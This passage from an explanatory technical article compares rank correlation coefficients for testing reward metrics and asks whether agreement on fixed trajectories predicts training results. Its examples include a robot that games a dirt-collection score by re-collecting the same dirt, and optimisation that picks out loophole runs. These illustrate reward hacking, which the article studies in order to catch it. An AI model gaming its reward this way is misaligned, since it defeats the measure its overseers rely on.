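A researcher can use the metric's purpose to list the critical pairs before calculating any scores. For a delivery robot, one pair might be a late delivery and a collision, and another a refusal to move and a risky shortcut. If the metric will be used to select the best policy, the list should also include pairs of strong candidates. Choosing the pairs in advance prevents the researcher from leaving out those the metric gets wrong. People should largely agree on the right order for each pair, because otherwise an apparent failure of the metric may reflect one person's taste.

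These critical pairs then need their own pass mark, separate from the overall coefficient. For example, a metric might pass only if its tau is at least 0.8 and it reverses no critical pair. If the goal is to choose the best run, the critical pairs could be the six among the best four trajectories. The metric that reverses those six then fails despite its tau of 0.82, while the metric that reverses the worst four passes with the same tau. If the goal is instead to avoid the worst outcomes, the critical pairs would be those among the worst four, and the second metric would fail.

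How much a pass shows depends on how the researcher chose the pairs. For a specified case, such as the crash versus the parked car, one calculation shows which trajectory the reward function scores higher. If the pairs are a sample from a larger class, such as all near-collisions, a perfect result can still be luck. If a metric ranks all m independent pairs correctly, its error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/m) with 95% confidence. This limit is 26% for ten pairs and 10% for 30, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 pairs.

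## Do rank-weighted coefficients catch what the standard ones miss?

Rank-weighted coefficients catch errors at the ranks they weight most heavily, but errors at other ranks barely affect them. Researchers who evaluate search engines developed several such coefficients because they mostly want to know which few systems are best.

### AP correlation

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, introduced AP correlation, which takes its name from average precision, a common score for search results. The calculation goes down the metric's ranking from the second place. At each place i, it takes the i − 1 trajectories above and finds the share that the person also ranks above the trajectory in place i. It then averages these shares and rescales the average to run from −1 to 1:

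AP correlation = 2/(n − 1) × [C(2)/1 + C(3)/2 + … + C(n)/(n − 1)] − 1,

where C(i) is the number of trajectories correctly placed above the one in place i. Unrelated rankings average 0, as with tau. A single error costs a whole share in second place, where there is only one trajectory above, but only 1/11 of a share in twelfth place.

For the metric that reverses the best four of 12 trajectories, the shares are 0 in places two to four and 1 in the other eight. The average is 8/11, so AP correlation is 0.45. For the metric that reverses the worst four, the shares are 1 in places two to nine and 8/9, 8/10 and 8/11 in the last three. The average is 0.947, so AP correlation is 0.89, while tau is 0.82 for both metrics.

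A high enough AP correlation also guarantees that the metric ranks the person's favourite first. If the metric ranks anything else first, every trajectory above the favourite is wrongly placed, so the favourite's share is 0. AP correlation is then at most 1 − 2/(n − 1), which is 0.82 for 12 trajectories and 0.98 for 100.

Yilmaz and colleagues prove that AP correlation equals tau in expectation when errors are spread evenly over the ranking, and falls below tau when errors are more common near the top. They tested this on search systems from the TREC 8 evaluation campaign, ranking the systems once with the full set of human relevance judgments and once with only the judgments of documents that some system had put first. Tau between the two rankings was 0.733 overall, but −0.378 among the ten best systems and 0.955 among the ten worst. AP correlation was 0.609, compared with 0.736 for an artificial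 ranking with the same tau and random errors.

Rank weights depend only on where errors occur, so they don't reveal whether the errors share a cause. The metric with a length bonus, which favoured long runs in all six of its errors, has an AP correlation of 0.66. The metric with six scattered errors has only 0.56, because three of its errors are among the first three places.

### Counting from the worst trajectory

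People rank catastrophic trajectories at the bottom, where AP correlation gives errors little weight. Flipping both rankings before calculating it shifts the weight to those trajectories. The metric that reverses the order of the worst four then scores 0.45, and the one that reverses the order of the best four scores 0.89. In Yilmaz and colleagues' TREC 8 data, flipping the rankings raised AP correlation from 0.609 to 0.760, while tau stayed at 0.733.

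Reversing the rankings isn't quite enough, because AP correlation takes each trajectory's position from the metric's ranking. Suppose a person ranks a collision as the worst of 12 trajectories. One metric ranks it second to last and another ranks it first, but both otherwise agree with the person. Working up from the bottom of the metric's ranking, AP correlation computes the share of trajectories below each one that the person also ranks below it. With either metric, only the collision has a share below 1, and its share is 0. Both metrics therefore score 0.82, even though the second ranks a collision as the best trajectory.

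The calculation can instead start at the bottom of the human ranking and move up, checking at each trajectory whether the metric also ranks it above those that humans ranked lower. The metric that ranks the collision first is now wrong at every step and scores 0.45, while the other still scores 0.82. Yilmaz and colleagues' symmetric version, which averages the two directions, gives 0.63 and 0.82. A researcher who cares about catastrophes should therefore base the calculation on the human ranking and start from the worst trajectory.

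### Weighted tau and rank-biased overlap

Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, keeps the structure of Kendall's tau but gives each pair a weight. Without ties,

weighted tau = (weight of concordant pairs − weight of discordant pairs) / weight of all pairs.

Vigna favours hyperbolic weights, which give each trajectory a weight of 1 divided by its position and each pair the sum of its two members' weights. The first and second trajectories have a pair weight of 1.5, and the eleventh and twelfth have a pair weight of 0.17. The weights of all 66 pairs add up to 34.1. Reversing the best four trajectories flips six pairs with a total weight of 6.25, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 2 × 6.25/34.1 = 0.63. Reversing the worst four flips six pairs with a total weight of 1.16, which gives 0.93. As with AP correlation, reversing the best four lowers the coefficient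 more, but the difference is smaller.

Adding the weights of the two trajectories in a pair matters when a metric ranks the worst trajectory above the best. That pair weighs 1 + 1/12 = 1.08 under addition. Multiplying would give it 1 × 1/12 = 0.08, less than the 0.5 it would give the pair of first and second trajectories. Vigna gives this as a reason for adding.

The positions can come from any reference ranking, which here would be the human one. With positions counted from the worst in the human ranking, the metric that puts the collision second to last scores 0.91 and the one that puts it first scores 0.23. When there is no reference, Vigna computes the coefficient once with each ranking's positions and averages the results.

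Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel proposed, compares which trajectories appear near the top. Ferro describes it through an imaginary reader who compares the first entry of both rankings, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. After each depth, the reader stops with a fixed probability. If p is the probability of continuing and A(d) is the share of entries that the two rankings have in common at depth d, then

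rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …].

When a metric reverses the best four trajectories, its ranking and the human one share no entries at depths one and two, two of three at depth three, and all of them from depth four. The rank-biased overlap is 0.78 with p = 0.9 and 0.21 with p = 0.5. Reversing the worst four instead gives 0.98 with p = 0.9. Vigna points out that this overlap measures similarity, not correlation, because it has no fixed minimum for opposite rankings. An overlap of 0.78 is therefore not comparable to a tau of 0.78.

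### Who chooses the weights?

The choice of weights can decide the result. Vigna compared two scores for the importance of about four million pages of the English Wikipedia, both based on how few links separate a page from others. Harmonic centrality puts pages such as "United States" and "United Kingdom" at the top, while closeness puts obscure and nearly isolated pages there, such as "Kharqan Rural District". The two scores agree almost exactly on the 89% of pages that can be reached from the graph's main connected part.

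| Weight of a page | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| Equal (Kendall's tau) | 0.92 |
| Falls logarithmically with rank | 0.91 |
| Falls as 1/rank | 0.28 |
| Falls as 1/rank² | 0.07 |

Vigna argues for 1/rank weights because logarithmic weights barely change tau and quadratic ones make most of the ranking irrelevant. This argument is about how informative the coefficient is on large graphs. Deciding how much worse it is to misorder two excellent robot runs than two mediocre ones still requires a value judgment.

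Using AP correlation still means choosing weights, because they follow from the random experiment that defines it. The experiment is to pick a trajectory other than the first, pick another from above it, and check whether the other ranking puts the two in the same order. Yilmaz and colleagues prefer this simple experiment to earlier weighted coefficients, which they say required arbitrary penalties. A researcher who has seen the scores can make the same metric look weak at 0.45 or strong at 0.89 by choosing which end of the ranking to count from, so the direction and the weights should be fixed beforehand.

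### Sampling error, ties and the zero point

Putting most of the weight on a few ranks can make a coefficient vary more from sample to sample, but it doesn't always. For a worthless metric on 12 trajectories, weighted tau with hyperbolic weights from the human ranking has a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.22 for both ordinary tau and AP correlation.

For a useful metric, AP correlation can be much less stable than tau. The metric in the earlier example separates three groups of four trajectories perfectly but orders the trajectories within each group at random. Its tau averages 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.08, while its AP correlation averages 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.14. Nearly 90% of the variance in AP correlation comes from places two to four. The earlier sample-size table for tau would therefore be too optimistic for AP correlation.

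The original AP correlation also has no rule for ties. In *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, Urbano and Marrero (2017) give two versions that handle them, corresponding to tau-a and tau-b. The first treats the human ranking as a true order without ties and averages the correlation over every way of breaking the metric's ties. They derive a formula for this average. In their example, the metric ties three of six items, and the six ways of breaking the tie give values from 0.09 to 0.32, with an average of 0.21. The second version allows ties in both rankings. It ignores the order within each tied group, computes the correlation going down each ranking in turn, and averages the two results.

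Ties near the top of a ranking lower AP correlation more than ties near the bottom. In one of Urbano and Marrero's illustrations, AP correlation is 0.88 without ties, 0.87 with ties near the bottom and 0.79 with ties near the top. Tau-a is 0.87 in both tied cases. The metric with only two values, which tied the best five of ten trajectories, has a tau-a of 0.56 but an AP correlation of 0.41.

Vigna's coefficient handles ties as tau-b does, but it sums the weights of pairs instead of counting them. None of these versions gives a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. Urbano and Marrero leave that case to future work.

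Some weighted coefficients also don't average to zero for unrelated rankings, a problem Lombardo (2025) tries to solve in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*. Ordinary tau does average to zero, because reversing any order of the trajectories flips the sign of its value, so the values cancel. They no longer cancel if a pair's weight depends on both rankings, because reversing the order then changes the weights too.

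An example with three trajectories shows this. Suppose humans rank them A, B, C. In one of the weighting schemes Lombardo considers, each trajectory's weight is the sum of 1/(human rank) and 1/(metric rank), and a pair's weight is the product of the two trajectories' weights.

| Metric's order | Tau | Weighted | Weighted and standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A C B | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
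| B A C | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| C A B | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.28 |
| B C A | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.28 |
| C B A | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

The last column applies Lombardo's correction, a smooth, increasing function that leaves −1 and 1 unchanged and makes the coefficient's average over random rankings zero. The function consists of two quadratic curves that meet at the original average. Finding the curves requires that average, the variance, and the part of the variance that comes from values below the average. Lombardo calculates these exactly for up to ten items and estimates them by sampling for longer rankings.

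After the correction, a coefficient of zero again means that the rankings are unrelated. Because the correction function is increasing, it doesn't change which of two metrics scores higher on the same trajectories with the same weights. It doesn't justify the weights or reduce sampling error, and Lombardo's treatment covers only rankings without ties. AP correlation and, on untied data, Vigna's coefficient don't need the correction because both take their weights from one ranking at a time.

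### Measures that use the size of the loss

Rank-based weights use rank as a proxy for how much is at stake, even when ranks are counted from the worst trajectory. The gap between ranks 11 and 12 gets the same weight whether it separates two clumsy deliveries or a clumsy delivery and a fatal collision. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a value for each trajectory as well as its rank.

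Suppose a person gives the best four trajectories 90, 89, 88 and 87 points, and the worst four 40, 35, 30 and −500, where the last is a collision. *Regret* is the difference in points between the best available trajectory and the one the metric ranks first. The metric that reverses the best four ranks the 87-point trajectory first, so its regret is only 3 points, despite an AP correlation of 0.45. A metric that ranked the collision first would have a regret of 590 points.

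Regret is suitable when the metric is used to select a single run, but it ignores everything below the first choice. The metric that reverses the worst four runs has zero regret, yet an engineer who used that metric to discard one run would throw out the run worth 40 and keep the collision. Regret on one set of candidates also depends heavily on luck, since a random choice picks the best of 12 runs one time in 12. Averaging regret over many sets is better.

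The mean maximum rank violation, which *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* used to compare robot policies, covers the whole ranking. For each item, it takes every other item that the metric puts on the wrong side of it and finds the largest difference in true value. It then averages these maxima over all items, counting 0 for an item without errors:

mean maximum rank violation = (1/n) × sum over i of the largest |value i − value j| among discordant pairs (i, j).

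In the example, the metric that reverses the best four trajectories has maxima of 3, 2, 2 and 3 for those four and 0 for the other eight. The mean is therefore 10/12, or about 0.8. The metric that reverses the worst four has maxima of 540, 535, 530 and 540.

| Metric | AP correlation | Regret | Largest violation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the best four | 0.45 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
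| Reverses the worst four | 0.89 | 0 | 540 | 179 |

If the last trajectory were a harmless failure worth 25 points, the second metric's mean would be 4.2 instead of 179, but its AP correlation would still be 0.89. But the mean can hide a rare error when there are many trajectories. A metric that only swaps the last two trajectories, which are 530 points apart, has a mean of 88 on 12 trajectories and would have about 11 on 100. Reporting the largest single violation as well would show such an error. Ferro also mentions τ_GAP, a coefficient that combines extra weight at the top with the size of the gap between two items.

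If a person has only ranked the trajectories, asking them about gambles can supply values that no weighting by rank could produce. In the car example, success is worth 10 and staying parked is worth 0. Someone who would leave the parking space only if the risk of a crash were below 1 in 10,000 implicitly values a crash at about −100,000.

### What a pass mark of 0.9 lets through

Researchers often use a fixed threshold to turn the coefficient into a pass-or-fail verdict. A tau of 0.9 is a common threshold in search-engine research, though Sanderson and Soboroff questioned it. Yilmaz and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Ellen Voorhees for this convention.

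Yilmaz and colleagues re-examined one conclusion that rested on tau. An earlier study had tested whether assessors could save work by judging only the documents that a single manual run retrieved (a manual run is a set of search results produced with human help). For most manual runs, the resulting order of systems had a tau of about 0.9 or more with the official order, and the study concluded that the shortcut worked. With one such run from TREC 7, tau was 0.954 across all systems, but the system ranked first under the shortcut was 11th in the official order. AP correlation was lower than tau, at 0.864.

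In a TREC 8 example, the system that appeared to be best was really 7th. Adding the manual systems to the automatic ones made the order at the top worse, yet tau rose slightly, from 0.940 to 0.945, while AP correlation fell from 0.876 to 0.854.

The same pass mark also becomes more lenient as the number of trajectories grows. A tau of 0.9 allows up to 5% of the pairs to be discordant, which is three pairs for 12 trajectories, 21 for 30 and 247 for 100. Moving the person's k-th-ranked trajectory to first place creates only k − 1 discordant pairs. A metric can therefore pass when the trajectory it ranks first is the one the person ranked 4th of 12, 22nd of 30 or last of 100. With 100 trajectories, it can also reverse the order of the person's top 22 and still have a tau of 0.91.

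A pass mark of 0.9 can also reject a perfect metric. At the level of human agreement in the Gran Turismo study, such a metric's tau with one person could be only 0.57. Vigna's two Wikipedia scores would pass because they correlate at 0.92, although their top pages have nothing in common.

Switching to AP correlation doesn't supply a better pass mark, since Ferro notes that researchers have no agreed thresholds for it. A pass mark stated in points lost is easier to defend. Suppose an engineer can accept losing five points on the choice of a run, but no reversal that loses more than 50 points. That engineer would accept the metric that reverses the best four and reject the one that reverses the worst four.

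## Does agreement on a fixed set predict results when the metric is put to use?

A rank coefficient measures how well the metric agrees with human rankings on existing trajectories. When an engineer uses the metric to train an agent or to pick the best of many candidates, the resulting trajectories are new, and most come from where the metric gives its highest scores. If the metric has a serious error there, training tends to produce trajectories that expose it, even if none of the ranked trajectories did.

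Suppose a cleaning robot works in a room with 10 units of dirt, and a metric scores it by how much dirt it picks up. A person ranks four recorded runs, A to D, by how clean the room is at the end.

| Run | Dirt picked up (the score) | Dirt left on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 10 |
| E (not recorded) | 24 | 6 |

On the four recorded runs, tau is 1. In run E, the robot picks up 4 units, then tips them out and picks them up again five times. It scores 24, although a run that picks up each unit only once can score at most 10. If the person had seen E and ranked it just below C, tau would have been 0.4. Even that value understates the problem, because an agent trained on this metric would produce runs like E almost every time.

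The more candidates an engineer searches through, the more a rare error matters. Suppose one run in 1,000 exploits a loophole. People rank these runs last and the metric ranks them first, but the two agree on the order of all other runs. Tau over all runs is then 0.996, and a sample of 12 has only a 1.2% chance of containing a loophole run. But if the engineer generates 1,000 new runs and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it exploits the loophole, and with 10,000 runs it is nearly certain to.

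Random errors do much less damage. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a tau of 0.59, the highest-scoring of 1,000 runs is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean in quality, compared with 3.2 for the best run. A metric with a tau of 0.59 and random errors can therefore be safer to optimise than one with a tau of 0.996 and a loophole.

### Two studies in which the coefficient helped

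Two small user studies of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) provide the most direct evidence that agreement on a fixed set can predict training results. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners picked the reward function that trained better agents 93% of the time with TAC and 65% without it. Each practitioner worked both with and without TAC, so differences in skill between people can't explain the gap. Without TAC, six did no better than chance.

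To find out which reward function was better, the researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, so one lucky run was unlikely to decide the comparison. But the conditions favoured TAC, since nearly every pair contained one very bad reward function and the reference ranking matched the final test by construction. The result therefore doesn't show that TAC can separate two good reward functions.

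The 2026 moon-landing study was harder because participants had to set the reward weights themselves. Muslimani and colleagues tested each person's final reward function in 125 landing attempts. The landing rate was 63% with TAC and 20% without it, but the standard errors were large, at 18 and 20 percentage points.

| TAC of final reward function | Saw TAC while tuning | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
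| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

One person accounts for all of the 20% in the group without TAC. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

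The table also shows how well the coefficient predicts landings, regardless of who saw it. Tau-b between TAC and landing rate is 0.51, about two standard deviations above the average for unrelated lists. No reward function with a TAC below 0.6 trained a successful agent. But for TACs between 0.61 and 0.75, landing rates varied from 0 to 100%, so the coefficient was a poor predictor of the outcome in that range.

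A reward function can rank trajectories well and still be hard to learn from. The reward function with a TAC of 0.73 gives 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It correctly ranks a landing above a failure, but an untrained agent rarely lands by chance and so gets almost no reward to learn from.

The functions with TACs of 0.68 and 0.62 had the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing, yet agents trained on the first never landed on the pad and agents trained on the second always did. The first penalised tilting more heavily and took off 0.1 points for every step with an engine on, so 100 steps with the main engine on would cancel the 10-point landing bonus. This may have discouraged agents from landing, but it can't be confirmed from the weights alone.

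### Higher agreement and worse behaviour

A robotics study found clearer cases in which the coefficient predicted the wrong result. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested six ways of learning a reward function from videos. In their simulated task, an agent with one of four bodies (a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper) pushes three blocks into a goal zone. They trained the reward models on videos of three bodies and tested them on the fourth, the medium stick.

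For each model, they ranked 400 held-out demonstrations by total learned reward and compared this ranking with the ranking by total true reward. The true reward came from the simulator's own reward function, not from human rankings. They then trained new agents on the learned rewards.

| Reward model | What it learned from | Tau | Agents trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF | Preferences between pairs of videos | 0.80 | Good |
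| XIRL | Successful videos only | 0.78 | Best, pushed in all three blocks |
| XIRL Mixed | Videos of mixed quality | 0.61 | Worst, got no block near the zone |
| Goal classifier | Images of the finished task | 0.61 | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | Mixed videos, grouped by quality | 0.52 | Good, slightly behind X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | Ranked sets of three videos | 0.44 | Poor |

XIRL Mixed has a higher tau than XIRL-Buckets but trained far worse agents. With 400 demonstrations, the difference in tau is unlikely to be due to chance. XIRL learns by aligning videos in time, on the assumption that they all end in success. When some end in failure, the model probably learns to treat any final state as a success. In one failed run that Mattson and colleagues plotted, the learned reward rose sharply at the end.

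X-RLHF had the highest tau, yet its agents learned to push as many blocks as possible in a single sweep, because the learned reward gave them little reason to continue once two blocks were in. Even a perfect tau does not guarantee the best training. The true reward has a tau of 1 with itself by definition, but agents trained on it did worse than those trained on XIRL's reward. The true reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, while XIRL's rises steadily as the agent makes progress.

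Mattson and colleagues suggest that a model can have a high tau even if it misjudges a small but critical set of states. Their demonstrations make this more likely because they came from agents that were trained on the true reward and then made worse by adding random actions. These agents' mistakes are random, so their runs may never reach the states that an agent would seek out to exploit an error in a learned reward.

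### Do R4's coefficients and returns point the same way?

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduced R4, a method that learns a reward function from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". At each training step, R4 takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and reduces the average squared difference between rank and rating. Spearman's rho depends on the same squared differences, so R4 in effect maximises rho on many small samples.

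The paper compares R4 with four other methods. For three simulated tasks, it reports both the TAC of the learned rewards and the true return of the agents trained on them. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Method | Walking: TAC | Return | Running: TAC | Return | Standing: TAC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
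| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |

On the walking task, the five methods rank in the same order by TAC and by return. On the standing task, tau between the two orders is 0.6, and the only discordant pairs are between methods whose agents all failed to stand. On the running task, the top four methods by return rank in reverse order by TAC, and tau is −0.2.

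On the running task, the returns of QPA, SURF and PEBBLE are too close to rank reliably, because they varied a lot between repeated runs. But R4 clearly trained the best agents there, and its TAC was much lower than that of the other three.

Part of this reversal may come from which trajectories were sampled. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* computes TAC on trajectories that occurred during training. If each method's TAC comes from its own agents, the five values are computed on five different sets of trajectories. An agent that soon learns to run well produces many trajectories of similar quality, which are harder to order. The comparison also depends on the simulator's reward, and in the paper's user study, people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns.

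### Training a model to maximise the coefficient

If a higher TAC usually helps, an obvious next step is to let a computer maximise it. The 44 rounds of adjustments that participants with TAC made on average led Muslimani and colleagues to develop Soft-TAC in 2026. TAC itself can't guide gradient-based training, because a small change in the reward function usually leaves every pair in the same order. Soft-TAC replaces the verdict on each pair with a smooth curve:

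Soft-TAC = average over pairs of y × tanh(α × (return of first − return of second)).

Here y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. With α = 1, a correctly ordered pair contributes 0.10 if the returns differ by 0.1 and 0.995 if they differ by 3. Training minimises 1 − Soft-TAC.

Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems about this loss, both in the limit as α goes to infinity. For the first, they assume that the labels contain no errors and that the model can represent at least one reward function that orders every training pair correctly. The reward functions with the lowest loss are then exactly those that order every training pair as the person did.

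This guarantee covers only the training pairs. In the cleaning example, "dirt picked up" and "dirt removed from the room" both order runs A to D correctly, so both have the lowest possible loss. They disagree completely about run E, and the ranking of A to D gives no basis for choosing between them.

The second theorem allows for random labelling errors, which may be more common on some pairs than on others. If each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and some reward function orders all pairs in the population correctly, then with unlimited data the errors do not change which reward function is best. The first condition fails when a bias makes most people choose the wrong trajectory.

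The experiments used α = 1, so neither theorem applies to them exactly. At a finite α, the model can also raise Soft-TAC by making its rewards larger. A correctly ordered pair whose returns differ by 0.5 contributes 0.46. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises that contribution to almost 1 but doesn't change the order, so TAC stays the same.

Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning from preferences, and with the reward function built into each environment.

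| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing, success rate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher (a robot arm), return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Soft-TAC did better than cross-entropy on all four tasks, but only the difference in lap times on the racing task was statistically significant. On the other three tasks, agents trained on the built-in reward did much better than those trained on either learned reward. In the racing task, the labels came from lap times rather than people, and the model learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0 and cross-entropy to 0.5, while the default was 1.0.

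The two losses reached such different weights because they respond differently to pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If the returns differ by 3 in the wrong direction, the slope of Soft-TAC's tanh curve is only 1% of its maximum, so the pair barely affects training. Under cross-entropy, the pair keeps about 95% of its maximum influence and can cancel out the correct pairs. Soft-TAC's weak response to such pairs helps when their labels are wrong, but it is equally weak when the labels are right, so a model that starts out badly wrong about a few rare, catastrophic trajectories may never be corrected.

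Soft-TAC also learned driving styles from people's rankings of 79 races. Cars trained to drive aggressively showed some signs of that style, such as leaving the track more often than cars trained with either alternative, but they did not attempt significantly more overtakes or finish in better positions.

### Why the training preferences can't serve as a test

When a metric is trained to maximize its rank correlation with a set of human preferences, a high correlation on those same preferences mainly shows that training worked. A reward function that adds up 11 weighted features can reproduce any order of 12 trajectories, even a random one, unless the features are redundant, and a neural network is far more flexible.

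The problem also affects data that influence training only indirectly. The Soft-TAC experiments used TAC to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep, too, so any preferences used for that decision are no longer independent evidence. The same is true when people do the tuning. In the moon-landing study, participants who saw TAC finished with an average TAC of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the others, but they had adjusted their weights to raise it. The landings are better evidence that TAC helped, because the trained agents produced new behaviour.

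### What a stronger check adds

The simplest improvement is to test the metric on trajectories that were not used to build it. Researchers should hold out whole trajectories, not just pairs, because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. With 159 rated clips, for example, they could train on pairs from 120 clips and test on the 741 pairs among the other 39, leaving out every pair with one clip from each group.

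Held-out trajectories can reveal overfitting, but they usually come from the same source as the training data. Mattson and colleagues held out 400 demonstrations, yet tau on them did not predict which rewards would train good agents. To find out how a metric performs in use, a researcher has to examine the behaviour it produces.

To test the metric in use, the researcher can train an agent on it, or select runs with it, and mix the new runs with older ones that people already consider good. People then rank all the runs without knowing which are which. If the new runs score higher than the old ones but people rank them lower, as they would with run E, the metric is wrong. If the new runs score poorly on the metric, the agent has failed to learn, and the metric may still be right. Training with several algorithms, as in the 2025 study, helps distinguish these cases.

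The number of runs limits what such a check can detect. If the trained agent does something unacceptable in 1% of its runs, an evaluator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Muslimani and colleagues wanted a measure that works before training because checking trained behaviour takes a lot of resources. They also warn that designers who keep revising a reward function after watching trained agents can fit it too closely to one algorithm or environment. A sensible compromise is to use the coefficient to reject poor draft reward functions, then train agents only on the few that remain.

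One check may not be enough, because an agent can discover a loophole late in training. R4 shows one way to repeat the check, although it collects feedback to improve the reward function. It keeps the agent's 50 latest trajectories and draws a third of its sample from those with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the others. In the experiments with this procedure, the simulator supplied the ratings. R4 collects feedback often at first and less often later, which suits learning but could miss a late exploit. A researcher looking for exploits should keep checking until training ends and sample more heavily from the highest-scoring trajectories.

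Each round needs new human judgments, because rankings already used to repair the metric have become training data. It also needs enough of them. In 2025, Ma and colleagues used TAC to filter reward functions that a language model had written for Gran Turismo, in a project separate from Soft-TAC. TAC predicted preferences between trained agents clearly better than chance only with around 100 preferences. People's standards may rise as they see better behaviour, so each round should include a few runs from earlier rounds to check whether the rankings are still comparable.
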